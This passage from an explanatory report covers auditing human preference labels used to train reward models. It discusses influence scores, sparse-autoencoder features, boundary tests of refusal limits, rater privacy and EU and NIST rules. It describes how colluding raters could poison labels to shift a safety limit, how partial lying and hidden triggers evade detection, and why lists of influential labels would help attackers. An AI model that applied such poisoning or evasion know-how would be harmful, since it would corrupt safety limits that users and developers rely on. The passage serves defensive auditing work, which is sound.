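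In the example with two colluders, each of their labels has an influence of −1.92 on the cost. Removing one colluder's 200 labels should therefore raise the cost by about 0.19, close to the true 0.21. For removing both colluders' labels, the estimate is 0.38 and the true change is 0.49. The method is accurate for small removals but less so for larger ones, so the auditor should confirm important results by retraining.

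Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the method to reward models based on Llama 3 8B. They let f be the loss on a small set of trusted comparisons, so a label with positive influence makes the model worse on those comparisons. They planted biased labels in sets of 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF. When 6.6% of the labels had been flipped to favour long answers, a flipped label had a higher influence score than an unflipped one 80% of the time. When 4.2% had been flipped to favour flattering answers, this happened 71% of the time. Other ways of scoring labels reached about 60%.

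The researchers also ran the method on the original dataset, with no planted errors, and had people check the 100 labels with the highest scores. The checkers judged 47 to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. But 38 of the flagged labels were correct and 15 were ties, so a developer who deleted all of them would lose a lot of valid data.

The choice of trusted comparisons largely determines which labels look suspicious. Min and colleagues needed only about 50, but when they took them from a different dataset, the 80% figure fell to 62%. If one strict psychiatrist supplied the trusted set, a lenient colleague's honest labels would look damaging. Min and colleagues also scored labels one by one. They did not test the natural extension of adding up the scores for each rater, and their experiments did not involve a cost model or people trying to avoid detection.

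Another way to find suspect labels is to examine the reward model's internal activity. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then used a network called a sparse autoencoder to separate the models' activity into features that people can often interpret. They kept 32 features related to safety, such as one that responds to content promoting harm. They then scored each comparison by how much more "safe" activity the preferred answer produced than the rejected one.

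Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of comparisons raised a small model's safety score on RewardBench from 92.3 to 94.2, and a larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing a random 4% gave scores of 93.0 and 94.3. Removing 10% helped less than removing 4%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the loss of rare borderline cases. Those cases matter most when auditing a safety limit, so it seems better to relabel low-scoring comparisons than to delete them. The features also come from a model trained on the suspect data, so they may miss a falsehood that the model has fully learned. Lists of influential labels need protection because they would help an attacker as much as an auditor.

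### Testing the model near the boundary

Training may have amplified any errors in the labels or left them with no effect, so the last step is to test the language model itself. Most safety tests use clearly harmful requests, and a slightly misplaced limit doesn't change how the model responds to those.

An auditor could adapt the method Li and colleagues used to build PluriHarms. They had an AI model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and then selected 150 prompts, mostly from the middle of the range. The auditor could do this for each harm category and find the level of harm at which the model refuses half of the requests. A panel with no connection to the original raters would say which requests it wants refused. If the model and the panel agree on theft and forgery but not on fraud, something probably went wrong in the fraud category.

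People have to rate the prompts, because the AI's intended harm levels correlated only moderately with human ratings in PluriHarms (0.59). The panel has to be fairly large, because raters disagreed most from the middle of the scale upwards. When opinion is evenly split, the share of raters who call something harmful has a standard error of 22 percentage points with a panel of five and 5 points with a panel of 100. To reliably detect a rise in the model's refusal rate from 50% to 60% after a change in the data, the auditor needs nearly 400 different prompts for each version of the model.

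The panel should also read the model's answers, since a borderline question can have a harmless answer. The test can then detect a limit that is too strict or too loose. It will not find a hidden trigger phrase unless someone happens to type it.

### What an audit cannot show

Auditing the dataset can't reveal a rater's intent, because a saboteur, a sincere campaigner and a person who misunderstood the guidelines can all supply the same labels. An auditor may find evidence of intent outside the dataset, such as messages between raters or payments from one source to several accounts.

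Collusion is especially hard to detect when it matches an opinion that many honest people hold. In the fraud example, 40% of honest raters would also call the borderline answers harmless, so no single false label looks wrong. Over many such items, however, the colluders' perfect agreement with each other would stand out. If they lie about only some of the items, they are harder to detect but shift the limit less.

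If nobody kept the raters' identities, the auditor can't measure concentration, compare raters or leave one out. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, rater codes are not reliably available in the datasets open to analysis, and records of what raters had previously seen are usually missing. Relabelling, influence scores and boundary tests still work without identities. They can show that the fraud limit is in the wrong place, but not how many raters put it there.

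For a small category, replacing the labels may take less work than investigating them. At the AIMS students' pace, 2,000 new labels would take about 32 hours. This corrects the limit without accusing anyone, but it leaves a saboteur free to tamper with the next category.

### Traceability, privacy and dissent

The records that make an audit possible can also expose the raters. Someone's labels on abortion, religion or insults to their own community may reveal their beliefs or identity. The instructions for the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* told participants that the aim was to collect data that nobody could trace to an individual. Replacing names with codes doesn't fully protect raters. If a category has eight raters in one language and the file lists their age and sexual orientation, a colleague could probably identify them.

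Raters may also fear for their jobs. A developer who can calculate how far each rater moves the limit could dismiss those who move it in an unwelcome direction. Raters who expect this will give the answers they think the developer wants. Agreement would rise, the audit would look better, and the developer would lose the dissent it may have hired them to provide. Companies have differed in how they treat disagreement. Coyne notes that Anthropic did not filter the workers who produced its helpfulness and harmlessness data by agreement. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and banned only a small number whose data was very poor.

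A reasonable compromise is to give each rater a lasting code and store the key linking codes to names separately, with someone who does not manage raters. Auditors would work with the codes. If a result looked suspicious, the developer would first arrange blind relabelling, and would look up a name only if the new labels pointed to a serious problem. The rater should then have a chance to explain. The developer could publish the effective number of raters in each category without releasing anyone's individual labels.

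The developer also has to decide when to destroy the key. Early deletion protects raters from leaks and later reprisals, but prevents anyone from tracing problems discovered afterwards. Keeping the key while the labels still shape a model in use would be defensible for ratings about self-harm or fraud, but harder to justify for ratings of writing style.

### What official guidance and law require

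The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its 2025 edition covers data poisoning, including attacks that change labels, and defences such as cleaning the training data and robust training. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance that gives developers a common vocabulary. It does not specify which records to keep about individual raters.

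The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its most detailed data rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 10 requires suitable data governance, including for annotation and labelling. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The technical documentation must describe the labelling procedures. The Act does not explicitly require a log of who gave which label, but a developer could reasonably keep one to meet these duties.

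Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, must instead document the type and origin of their training data and how they obtained, selected and curated it. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a documentation form that also covers the methods and resources used for annotation. A developer could complete the form by describing labelling in general terms, without stating how many people labelled each category of harm.

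Under EU data protection law, records that identify raters only by code are still personal data for a developer that can link the codes to names. The developer therefore needs a lawful basis for keeping them and may keep them only as long as their purpose requires. Protecting a safety limit from tampering is a plausible purpose, but the developer would have to choose that purpose and set a retention period before collecting the labels.
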